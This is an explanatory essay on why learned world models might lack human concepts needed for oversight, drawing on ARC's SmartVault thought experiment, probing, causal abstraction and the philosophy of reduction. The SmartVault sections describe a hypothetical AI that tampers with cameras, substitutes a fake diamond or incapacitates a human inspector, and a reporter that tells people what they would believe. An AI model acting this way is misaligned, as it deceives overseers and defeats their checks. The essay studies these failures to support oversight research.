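# Why learned world models might omit the high-level concepts humans need for oversight

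## How a model could predict well and still lack human concepts

In machine learning, a world model is the set of internal states and rules a system uses to predict what it will observe next, including how those observations depend on its own actions. Engineers rarely write such models by hand. Instead, they train a neural network on recordings such as video, text or readings from a robot's joints. The training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the network's numerical parameters in small steps to make its predictions more accurate. A system trained this way is a predictor. Companies sometimes use "world model" for the whole product. For example, Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) uses the term for an AI system that represents an environment internally and simulates what will happen in it.

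Overseeing a system means judging whether what it does, or proposes to do, is acceptable. People make these judgments using ordinary concepts, such as whether a diamond is still in a room or whether a patient agreed to an operation. Each such concept is a high-level variable. The detailed state of the world determines its value, but the value omits nearly all of that detail, much as the temperature of a room omits the position of each molecule. Training for prediction rewards accurate forecasts, whatever variables the network uses to make them, so a good predictor may or may not contain the concepts that people use for oversight.

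### The diamond in the SmartVault

The best-known statement of the problem is a story in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A diamond sits in a building, the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system works them instead. The system's main component is a model that takes the camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage gets the highest rating from that second model.

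Many of those sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The footage would look perfect and the rating would be high. Christiano and colleagues think adding cameras is sensible, but they do not want to depend on it, because the owner would be installing more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

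Yet the predictor forecast the footage correctly. Suppose a thief hangs a painted screen in front of the camera, and an hour later the screen rips. A predictor that forecasts both the uneventful hour and the rip must contain some trace of the screen in its internal calculations. The information the owner wants is therefore in the predictor in some form, but it is difficult to extract.

Christiano and colleagues make "in some form" precise by supposing that the predictor works as a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on those that point to it. The actions and the video are observable variables. The variables between them are latent, which means the model infers them and never observes them directly. One latent variable might stand for the voltage on a wire and another for whether the diamond is in the room. In this picture, people also have a Bayes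 net, with its own latent variables.

Some differences between the two nets are harmless. A person may have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point. A short program can translate between them by going through the points, finding the diamond, and checking which of the person's categories covers that spot. Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they have no precise way to say what such translations should be in general, or even why one should expect them to exist. Training might also fail to find the right translation, since a component trained to answer people's questions (a "reporter") might learn to say what a person would believe on seeing the footage.

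Robotics has since moved towards the SmartVault's design. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system pretrained on more than 10,000 hours of robot video that can generate a video and then the action, or an action and then the video that would follow. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Chen, 2026) reports that existing models of this type often predict motion wrongly in open-ended settings, and act wrongly as a result. The SmartVault story is about the problem that would remain if the predictions were right.

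### Why the familiar variables might go

Christiano and colleagues consider improving the human model of the world directly, by searching for the changes to people's Bayes net that would let them predict best. Ideally, the search would add, for example, an account of how transistors behave and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But in the worst case, they write, the best net "may simply throw away all of those familiar nodes". Or it may keep the nodes but change what they stand for, which is as bad, and worse if nobody notices. A person who adopted such a net could predict the footage very well but have no idea how to tell whether the diamond was there.

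They take this possibility seriously because gradient descent and people acquire knowledge differently. Gradient descent keeps whatever parameter changes improve prediction, while people extend their picture of the world through argument, experiment and observation, making changes that they understand. Because the steps of the two processes do not correspond, there is no particular reason to expect both to reach the same knowledge with the same effort. For example, they suggest that training a more powerful version of AlphaFold, the network that predicts the shapes into which proteins fold, might well take much less effort than training a model that can explain why a given protein folds as it does, in which case the best theories in biology could someday be networks that nobody can interpret.

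The comparison with science makes it plausible that a predictor will have knowledge that people lack, but it doesn't follow that the predictor will lack concepts that people have. A chemist who learns quantum mechanics can still think about diamonds. A predictor would drop a familiar concept only if something else predicted at least as well, and the comparison doesn't show that this would happen. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that it does. They use a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. The situation counts even if it is improbable, so their phrase "may throw away" describes what could happen, not what is likely.

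### Lower, higher and messy

A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when the model's variables do not correspond in any simple way to the variables people think with. Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch, which worry them to quite different degrees.

In a lower-level mismatch, the predictor models the world in finer detail than people do, for instance using atoms where people think of solid bodies. Most readers picture this case first. The authors find it useful for making up examples but don't think it very likely. If it did happen, they think it would probably be one of the easier mismatches to fix, because scientists are good at working out how new structures implement old ones.

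A model could also lack human concepts because it works at a higher level than they do. An AI system might forecast the course of a society from principles about memes and institutions that never refer to what any individual believes or prefers. It could still predict what a particular woman will say tomorrow. But an overseer might want to know whether she consented to something, and the forecast did not use that variable.

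The authors worry "by far most" about a messy mismatch, in which the predictor's variables are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not be anything a person would recognise as abstractions. They can say little about what this would look like, but they suggest rules of thumb mixed with factual beliefs, or reasoning over a web of correlations that captures real regularities without any hierarchy. As evidence, they cite the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some of the internal structure but a good deal remained unfamiliar.

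That evidence is ambiguous because computation that nobody has deciphered could be either alien or familiar. The authors say they also find the optimistic reading, that it is familiar, plausible. The ambiguity remains five years later. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) calls GPT-5.6, one of OpenAI's language models, a "giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". This describes how little of the model's computation people can understand, and leaves open whether that computation is alien.

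People can also be the ones missing a concept. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study cases where the relations among people's existing concepts can't be reconciled because a concept is missing. They detected such cases in the representations of large pretrained models, and adding the missing concept to an interpretable model brought its concepts closer to those of the pretrained model. People may therefore need to learn new concepts to resolve some mismatches.

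### Where the idea came from

The worry began with agents' goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent whose programmers define its goal in terms of its model of the world, and which then replaces that model with a better one. For example, an agent with a classical model of physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the motion of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, the goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc also noted that programmers can attach values by hand only to a model they understand, and that they may not understand a model learned from experience.

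His remedy was to use a function φ to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If *U* gives a value to every old state, averaging *U* over this distribution gives a value to the new state. He chose φ, together with a map in the opposite direction, so that each model could simulate the other as closely as possible, both in how states change under each action and in what the agent's sensors report. He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, believes the corridor has four positions, and discovers that it has five. The best translation from ten runs matched each end to the corresponding old end and split the middle position about evenly between the two old inner ones. The agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

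The example is easier than it looks, because the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end, so its sensors alone identify the state it values. In the SmartVault, the camera may fail to identify the state that people value. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said that it was not computationally tractable for large models. Christiano and colleagues, who credit him with the first write-up of the problem that they know of, think his method is open to the same kind of counterexample as their own proposals.

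*Ontology identification problem*, an undated entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, asks how one would program an agent with unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately precise, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. But programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model represents it. Suppose the agent considers every computer program, up to some length and running time, that could predict the images from its webcam. Any program that predicts well presumably represents the agent's surroundings somehow, but no general rule gives the number of diamonds in the world that an arbitrary program represents. Asking for images of diamonds does not help, because the agent could hold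 pictures up to the webcam.

In a comment beneath the entry, Christiano objected that this difficulty came from the toy example. He argued that nobody would write a serious goal by hand into a fixed model of physics. A system would learn what "programmer" means from its perceptions, and could relearn it the same way if its model of physics changed. He granted that getting agents to care about things in the world was a real problem. The SmartVault shows how learning from perceptions may go wrong. Every example from which the system learns "the diamond is there" is also an example of "a person watching would think the diamond is there".

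Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that what people value is mostly a function of latent variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. They want a stranger to be happy, not just to smile convincingly. But a person's observations may never determine the values of these variables. The person may never estimate them, as with the happiness of somebody they will never meet or think about. The variables may also match nothing in the AI system's model or in the physical world, as with the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

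Wentworth argued that an AI system that adopts the human model may predict badly, while one that doesn't may have nothing in its model that corresponds to the things people care about. But he saw reason for hope in concepts like "tree", which names a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. Examining one tree helps an observer predict what others are like, so a mind with a radically different model could discover the pattern too.

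In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would be well on the way to solving the problem, or at least to understanding why it is difficult. The Alignment Research Center ran a prize competition in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. By 2025, according to the center's *Competing with sampling*, it had narrowed its goal to understanding a network's outputs better than is possible by running the network on random samples. Christiano now rests the programme on two bets. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

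### The argument in steps

The argument that runs through these works has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training selects a predictor for how well it predicts its observations.
2. Many different internal models predict those observations equally well.
3. Some of these models lack a given human concept, such as whether the diamond is in the room.
4. Oversight needs that concept.
5. So good prediction does not guarantee that oversight is possible.

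The argument shows only that accurate prediction does not guarantee human concepts, and one possible accurate predictor without them is enough to establish this. Predicting whether oversight will in fact fail also requires knowing which of the equally accurate models gradient descent tends to find, which the argument does not address. Premise 1 is true but incomplete, because the size of the network, the computation available for each prediction and the choice of data also favour some models over others.

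How much premise 2 allows depends on how much the predictor has to predict. If it only has to predict a fixed set of footage from one camera, the premise is close to trivial, because endlessly many mechanisms could produce the same images. Far fewer models could also correctly predict what appears when the screen rips, what a jeweller's scales will read next week, and how all of this changes under actions that nobody has yet tried.

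Most of the dispute is about what "lack" means in premise 3. The predictor with a variable for every point in space has no variable for the diamond's location, but a few lines of code can compute it, so this omission is not a serious problem. Christiano and colleagues think the hard cases are those in which a familiar concept is such a complicated function of the predictor's internals that a translator could invent the answer people are looking for and they could not tell.

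The objection to premise 4 that people can go and look in the vault has two problems. Christiano and colleagues treat a person who visits the vault as one more sensor, and consider the case in which the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report. The simpler problem is that people can only look after a plan has been carried out, while an owner choosing among a thousand plans needs to know beforehand whether each one would leave the diamond in the vault.

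## What it means for a model to contain a concept

Whether a predictor lacks a concept depends on what would count as having it. Take the concept "the diamond is in the room", and a neural network whose internal state on any given input is a long list of numbers, its activations. Someone who says that the network has this concept could be making any of four claims:

1. Information: the state carries information about whether the diamond is there.
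2. Usable information: a reader with limited computing power can extract that information.
3. Separate encoding: some part of the state stands for the diamond's presence, apart from everything else, in a simple form.
4. Use: the network relies on that part when it makes predictions.

Each claim can be false while the ones above it are true, so "the model omits the concept" can also mean four different things. Some of these omissions should worry an overseer much more than others.

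### Information

Information theory measures uncertainty about a variable *Y* by its entropy, *H*(*Y*). The mutual information between *Y* and a state *X* is the amount by which seeing *X* reduces that uncertainty:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

If the diamond is in the room half the time, the entropy of its presence is 1 bit. A model state that always shows whether the diamond is there carries 1 bit of information about its presence, and an unrelated state carries none.

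Networks satisfy this claim very easily. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely give a different internal state to every different text. Two texts could share a state only if the parameters happened to take particular values. Random initialization has zero probability of producing those values, and gradient descent doesn't produce them later. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no shared states. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, so coarse rounding could give two texts the same state. Otherwise, the state determines the text and therefore every fact that the text determines.

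The theorem also covers untrained networks. A language model with random parameters can't predict anything, but its states carry full information about the grammar of every sentence it receives. Similarly, a network that stores every pixel of a photograph has all the photograph's information about whether it shows a dog, even if no part of the network computes "dog". Showing that a network's states carry information about a concept is therefore weak evidence that the network has the concept in any sense an overseer would care about.

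The data-processing inequality is a theorem that computing on an input can't add information about the world that the input lacked. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) uses it to show that the representations in BERT, an early language model, can't contain more information about a word's grammatical role than the sentence does. Likewise, if a situation with the diamond and one without it give the SmartVault's predictor exactly the same inputs, its internal state can't distinguish them. No method of reading the network will help, so the vault would need better sensors.

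### Information that a reader can use

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because unlimited computation would break the code, but they are almost worthless to a reader who can't break it.

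Their definition starts from a set 𝒱 of prediction rules that the reader is able to use, such as all linear rules or all networks of a certain size. A rule assigns probabilities to the possible values of *Y*, and its surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in 𝒱 can reach when it sees *X*, and *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y* | ∅) is the lowest it can reach without seeing anything. The usable information is the difference:

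*I*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y* | ∅) − *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y* | *X*)

Suppose again that the diamond is there half the time. Without the network's state, the best rule has an average surprise of 1 bit. If the best rule in 𝒱 always gives the truth a probability of 90% when it can use the state, its average surprise falls to about 0.15 bits, so the state has about 0.85 bits of usable information. If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

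When 𝒱 is limited, computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message makes it far more useful to someone who can only read plain text, even though it doesn't raise the message's mutual information with anything. Xu and colleagues make the same point about image recognition, where a network turns pixels into features from which a very simple rule can predict the label. The network that only stores pixels hasn't computed such features, so a simple rule can predict very little about dogs from what it stores.

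How much information is usable depends on the decoder as well as the representation, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also stresses. For example, a predictor's state might record whether the camera shows a diamond and whether someone has tampered with the camera. If tampering always reverses the picture, the diamond is present when an untampered camera shows it or a tampered one doesn't. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear rule can extract nothing about the diamond from these two facts, but a very small neural network can compute without error whether it is present. It would be odd to say that this predictor had omitted the diamond in any worrying sense.

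Recovering a text from a transformer's states can take very different amounts of computation, depending on which states are available. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that goes through the text position by position, trying entries from the model's vocabulary until one reproduces the observed state. Its worst-case time grows only linearly with the length of the text, but it needs the state at every position. The final state alone also determines the text, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the general problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

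### Separate encoding, and probes that do the work themselves

Researchers usually look for a concept with a probe, a small model trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. When the probe works, the concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and states where the diamond is present lie further along that direction than states where it is absent.

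Separate encoding requires more than a successful probe. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses a definition that divides a system's detailed variables into blocks that don't overlap. Each high-level variable has its own block, and a function of that block gives its value. One more block holds the leftover detailed variables. The SmartVault predictor that has a variable for every point in space doesn't meet this definition. Its information about the diamond is usable, but the variables that determine the diamond's location also determine the location of everything else in the room.

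Individual neurons rarely correspond to concepts, so researchers generally allow a change of coordinates before looking for blocks. They disagree about how much change to allow. Many accept only linear changes because they hypothesize that networks encode concepts linearly, though some small networks clearly encode variables in other ways.

A probe may also succeed because it has learned to compute the concept itself, even if the model doesn't contain it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with ELMo, another early language model. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the probes again. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. A linear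 probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the neural network learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its success on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores the probe's selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents it as the check on probe accuracy. Measuring selectivity can change conclusions. For example, ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0), so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better. However, selectivity only detects memorisation. A probe that had learned to recognise dogs from stored pixels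 might do badly on random labels and so have high selectivity. Running the same probe on the raw photograph would show that the probe itself was recognising the dogs.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the worry altogether. They think the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information. Any probe gives a lower bound on it, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best one they can train. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. This is correct for information but wrong for the other three claims. They come close to saying so themselves when, after showing that BERT's representations contain the same information about grammar as the original sentence, they conclude that the field needs a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

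Whether the predictor or the probe does the computing matters to an overseer because people can label only the plans they understand. If they could label every case, a large probe that computed the right answer would be good enough. A probe that has to compute the diamond's location will learn to do so from simple thefts, and may fail on an elaborate one. If the predictor already computes the location as part of forecasting the footage, the probe only has to find the result.

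### Use

A model can encode a variable perfectly without the variable affecting its behavior. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical copy of a language model with one added neuron, whose value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A linear probe could read gender from this neuron without error, but the neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original on every input.

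Researchers test whether a network uses a concept by changing the internal variable thought to represent it and checking whether the output changes in the way the concept implies. This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which compares the network with a simpler algorithm that has the concept as one of its variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for explaining neural networks.

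*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates causal abstraction with a puzzle. The input is a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether the shapes match, checks whether the faces match, and compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way, an experimenter runs it on a base input, such as two identical shapes and two different faces, for which the answer is "no", and on a source input with identical faces. They then copy the part of the state that supposedly holds "the faces match" from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. If the hypothesis is right, the answer becomes "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm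 give the same answer.

In general, translating and intervening must give the same result in either order. A map τ translates states of the detailed system *L* into states of the high-level model *H*, and a map ω translates interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. For every allowed intervention *i* on *L*, running *L* under *i* and translating the result with τ must give the same outcome as running *H* under ω(*i*).

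In trained networks that solve this puzzle, researchers could not find groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but they did find matches after rotating the coordinates of a layer. For a state to represent something, it must carry the information and the network must use it. Geiger and colleagues add that the state must also be able to be wrong. For example, if two different faces put the network into the state that normally goes with matching faces, and it answers wrongly as a result, it has misrepresented the faces.

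Some concepts are too coarse for this test to be well defined. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of total cholesterol, the sum of one type that lowers the rate of heart disease and one that raises it. Raising total cholesterol has no definite effect on heart disease unless the type is specified. "The diamond is in the room" may have the same defect, since it covers both a diamond bolted to its stand and a diamond already tied to a thief's fishing line. The paper proposes treating an intervention on such a concept as a probability distribution over the detailed interventions it could stand for.

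### Any network, any algorithm

Rotation is one example of an alignment map, an invertible function φ that describes a network's state in new coordinates. The experimenter makes the swap in the new coordinates, then applies the inverse of φ to return to the original coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be simple.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be arbitrarily complicated, every network implements every algorithm for the task it solves. The theorem has five assumptions:

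1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough, and its layers are suitably ordered, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that the state always identifies the input, so a complex enough map can compute what the algorithm would output after any swap. The third means that some state always makes the network give that output, and the map can be built to produce that state.

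The experiments went further than the theorem by showing that the maps also fitted networks that could not do the task. In one test, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the language model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has a single internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible neural network as the map, Sutter and colleagues reached almost perfect interchange accuracy on models with random parameters. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly from the start. By contrast, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own.

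Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any concept that a network encodes in another way, but if they allow all maps, they will find every concept in every network. They have no principled way to choose a limit between the two.

A toy circuit from Geiger and colleagues illustrates the problem. The circuit solves the puzzle about shapes and faces by computing the answer from all four items in one step. It also records whether the shapes match, but nothing uses that record, and it never checks the faces separately. Yet an observer can define "the faces match" as "the record agrees with the answer", and this definition is always correct. With suitable interventions, the circuit then counts as implementing the step-by-step algorithm. But the interventions are strange, because to make the circuit behave as if the shapes didn't match, the experimenter has to change the record and also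 replace the circuit's rule for computing the answer.

### Which maps to allow

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They agree that a network implements every algorithm in this minimal sense, because the map does let an experimenter control the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every such claim explains anything. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle against loose definitions of what it means for a physical system to compute. They think the map should be restricted because an explanation should help people predict what a system will do in cases they haven't yet observed. If a child solves the puzzle by comparing pairs, for example, we expect the child to cope when arrows replace the faces. A map unrelated to how the system works gives us no basis for that kind of prediction.

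There is some evidence for this. When Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names, accuracy collapsed. But the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, even in random networks, so an ordinary held-out test isn't strict enough.

Restricting the map to linear functions isn't enough either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a linear map can combine a direction that only distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that affects outputs. In the language model Pythia, they found a map under which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule and the model doesn't follow one.

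Their other example is a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 has a variable for carrying the one. The 8-billion-parameter model adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The researchers used a linear map to find a candidate for the variable, and swapping its value changed answers by ten, as the hypothesis predicts. But when they deleted the two dimensions that the map had picked out, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, so the model was apparently adding without them. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The model might also have a carry variable elsewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

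Successful interventions are therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a concept. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards: giving each concept its own block of variables, penalising maps that hide causal influences, and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

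For the SmartVault, the most relevant safeguard is requiring that a map work on new cases, which is also the hardest to apply. An overseer can test a map for "the diamond is there" only on thefts that people understand, because nobody has labels for the thefts they don't understand, which are the ones the map is meant to get right.

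## Reduction and multiple realizability

There is a short argument that the right map must exist and that people can therefore find it. The detailed physical facts determine whether the diamond is in the room, since two worlds that matched particle for particle couldn't differ in whether it was there. A good predictor represents those facts, so the diamond's presence is a function of what the predictor represents. People can then tell whether the diamond is there by working out that function.

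Philosophers call this kind of dependence on physical facts supervenience, and few of the philosophers discussed below would deny it for diamonds, money or pain. The premise about predictors is more doubtful, because a real predictor represents only some of the physical facts. But even if it represented all of them, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a mathematical function can be any assignment of outputs to inputs, and some assignments have no description shorter than a complete table.

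If the predictor's state consisted of just 300 yes-or-no facts, such a table would need a row for every combination, which is 2<sup>300</sup> rows, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Some functions of 300 facts are easy to compute without a table, such as whether most of the answers are "yes", but Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every yes-or-no function of *n* such facts needs a circuit with roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n* components. So knowing only that a concept supervenes on the predictor's state, we can't tell whether computing it would take one line of code or a circuit with more components than the observable universe has atoms.

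Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, distinguishes between knowing that an explanation exists in principle and producing it. His example is the physicist Richard Feynman, who had helped to create the theory that describes electrons but remarked in the mid-1950s that he didn't understand why superconductivity occurs. If that theory is complete, the explanation was already implicit in it, but John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer still had to find it, and won a Nobel Prize for doing so. Similarly, an overseer who knows only that the predictor's state determines whether the diamond is there still has to find out how it does.

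Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether sciences such as psychology and economics reduce to physics. This is close to the question of how long the function is for the concepts people use.

### Bridge laws and money

In the standard account, which Ernest Nagel set out in 1961, scientists reduce one theory to another by deriving its laws from the other's laws. Because the two theories use different vocabularies, the derivation needs bridge laws that connect their terms. Millikan (2021) gives a simple example in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. To derive this rule from chemistry, we identify baking soda with NaHCO<sub>3</sub>, sourness with the presence of hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. If every human concept had a translation this short into a predictor's variables,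 an ontology mismatch would be a minor problem.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that pain has no such translation. Anyone who identifies pain with a brain state has to name a physical and chemical state that every creature in pain is in, whether it has the brain of a mammal, a reptile or an octopus. It must also be a state that no creature unable to feel pain could be in. Putnam thought it very unlikely that any state meets both conditions. The same pain can apparently occur in many different kinds of brain, which makes it a case of multiple realizability, where many different low-level arrangements, called realizers, can produce one high-level property.

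Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to the sciences in general. Suppose that a law of economics or psychology has the form "*S*<sub>1</sub> situations bring about *S*<sub>2</sub> situations". To reduce it to physics, one needs a physical law and two bridge laws:

*P*<sub>1</sub> → *P*<sub>2</sub>, with *S*<sub>1</sub> ↔ *P*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> ↔ *P*<sub>2</sub>

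His example is Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good, because people spend their debased coins and hoard the sound ones. Every payment is a physical event, so physics covers all of them. But people have paid with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques. A physical description that fitted all payments and nothing else would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated cases joined by "or". If payments matched a single physical kind, he wrote, it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

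Fodor accepted that each particular payment is a physical event, but denied that payments as a class correspond to a class used in physics. He thought that reductionists had confused these two claims. The argument for recovering the diamond has a similar gap. Its premises establish that each situation containing the diamond is some physical situation, but a short translation also requires those situations to form a class that can be described briefly in the predictor's variables.

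He also imagined an immortal "econophysicist" who waits until history is over and then finds a physical description that fits every payment anyone ever made. Only checking every payment one by one could show that the description was right. It would also fail as a law, because it would leave out the kinds of money that people could have invented but didn't. An overseer with a long list of labelled cases is in much the same position, and the list can't include every case that will come up later.

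### Jade

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) accepted that pain has many realizers but drew the opposite conclusion. His analogy is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found all of them green, and then learn that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence that nephrite is. "Jade is green" is two generalizations, and evidence for one does not support the other.

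Philosophers call a generalization projectible if the examined cases give reason to expect the same of the next case. Generalizations about arbitrary lists of things are not projectible. If they were, green emeralds would confirm that everything that is an emerald or a raven is green, and hence that ravens are green. Joining cases with "or" is not a problem when the cases are alike, as in "African emeralds or other emeralds", which just means "emeralds".

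Kim then asked why pain should be any different from jade. Suppose that pain has one neural basis in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, and that these have as little in common as Putnam and Fodor believed. Suppose also that experiments on humans show that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. This happens because of how human brains are wired, so we have no reason to expect the same of Martians, whose brains are wired differently. The causal powers of a particular pain depend entirely on the physical state that realizes it. If those states have different powers, "pain" covers several kinds of thing, and each needs its own science.

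If a concept's realizers share a feature that explains why they behave alike, a description of that feature is shorter than a list of the realizers. If they share no such feature, the concept supports no generalizations that hold across them.

The dilemma gives some reason for optimism about predictors. If a concept's cases behave alike, a predictor that represents the concept can use old cases to forecast new ones, while a predictor that treats every realizer separately has to learn each from scratch. For example, a predictor that has learned from coins and banknotes how people treat good and bad money can forecast what will happen to the better cigarettes in a prison camp where cigarettes serve as money. Training for prediction therefore favors learning concepts that support generalizations. A short translation of such a concept would describe the same common feature that makes the generalizations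 work.

By the same reasoning, training doesn't reward a predictor for learning a concept whose cases have nothing in common, even if people care about it. The concepts most likely to be omitted are therefore those that matter to people for reasons that have little to do with prediction.

Mixed realizers don't always prevent generalization. Biologists have well-confirmed models of how altruism evolves that depend on fitness, roughly an organism's ability to survive and reproduce, and organisms achieve fitness in many different physical ways. Realizers may also share a role rather than a material. Kim allows that all pains could share a pattern of typical causes and effects. Similarly, people accept shells, banknotes and cheques because they expect other people to accept them. This short description of money refers to people's expectations, so a predictor that modelled only shells, paper and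 ink couldn't represent it.

The physical realizers of a high-level kind may also be less varied than they look. *Multiple Realizability*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that early critics asked whether such realizers have nothing in common, since if all examples of memory are similar, they may share some neural property. The entry holds that memory is probably multiply realizable and water is not.

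Kim recommended "local" reductions, with bridge laws that hold for one species or one type of structure at a time. A probe trained on thefts that people understand may be local in this sense, even if nobody intended it. It would be like a test for jade developed only on jadeite, which might not work on nephrite, the other mineral called jade. Nobody would know how the probe responds to thefts unlike those it was trained on.

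### What the full physical facts leave to add

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, rejected Putnam's and Fodor's argument for a different reason. He saw nothing wrong with low-level explanations, or with laws that join many alternatives with "or".

Putnam described a board with two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one with one-inch sides. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side passes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam thought the sizes and shapes explain this, and that an account of every atom in the peg and the board would be a terrible explanation or none at all. Sober replied that the atomic account is longer than most people want but still explains why the peg fits. An explanation can be broad, covering many pegs at once, or deep, giving the details of one. He thought choosing between them is a matter of taste.

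He pointed out that the law "water boils above 100°C" covers water at 101°C, or at 102°C, and so on. Nobody objects to this list, because "above 100°C" conveniently abbreviates it. Whether a statement looks like a list also depends on the vocabulary. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" for the reverse. To someone who grew up with these words, "green" means "grue before the date or bleen after it".

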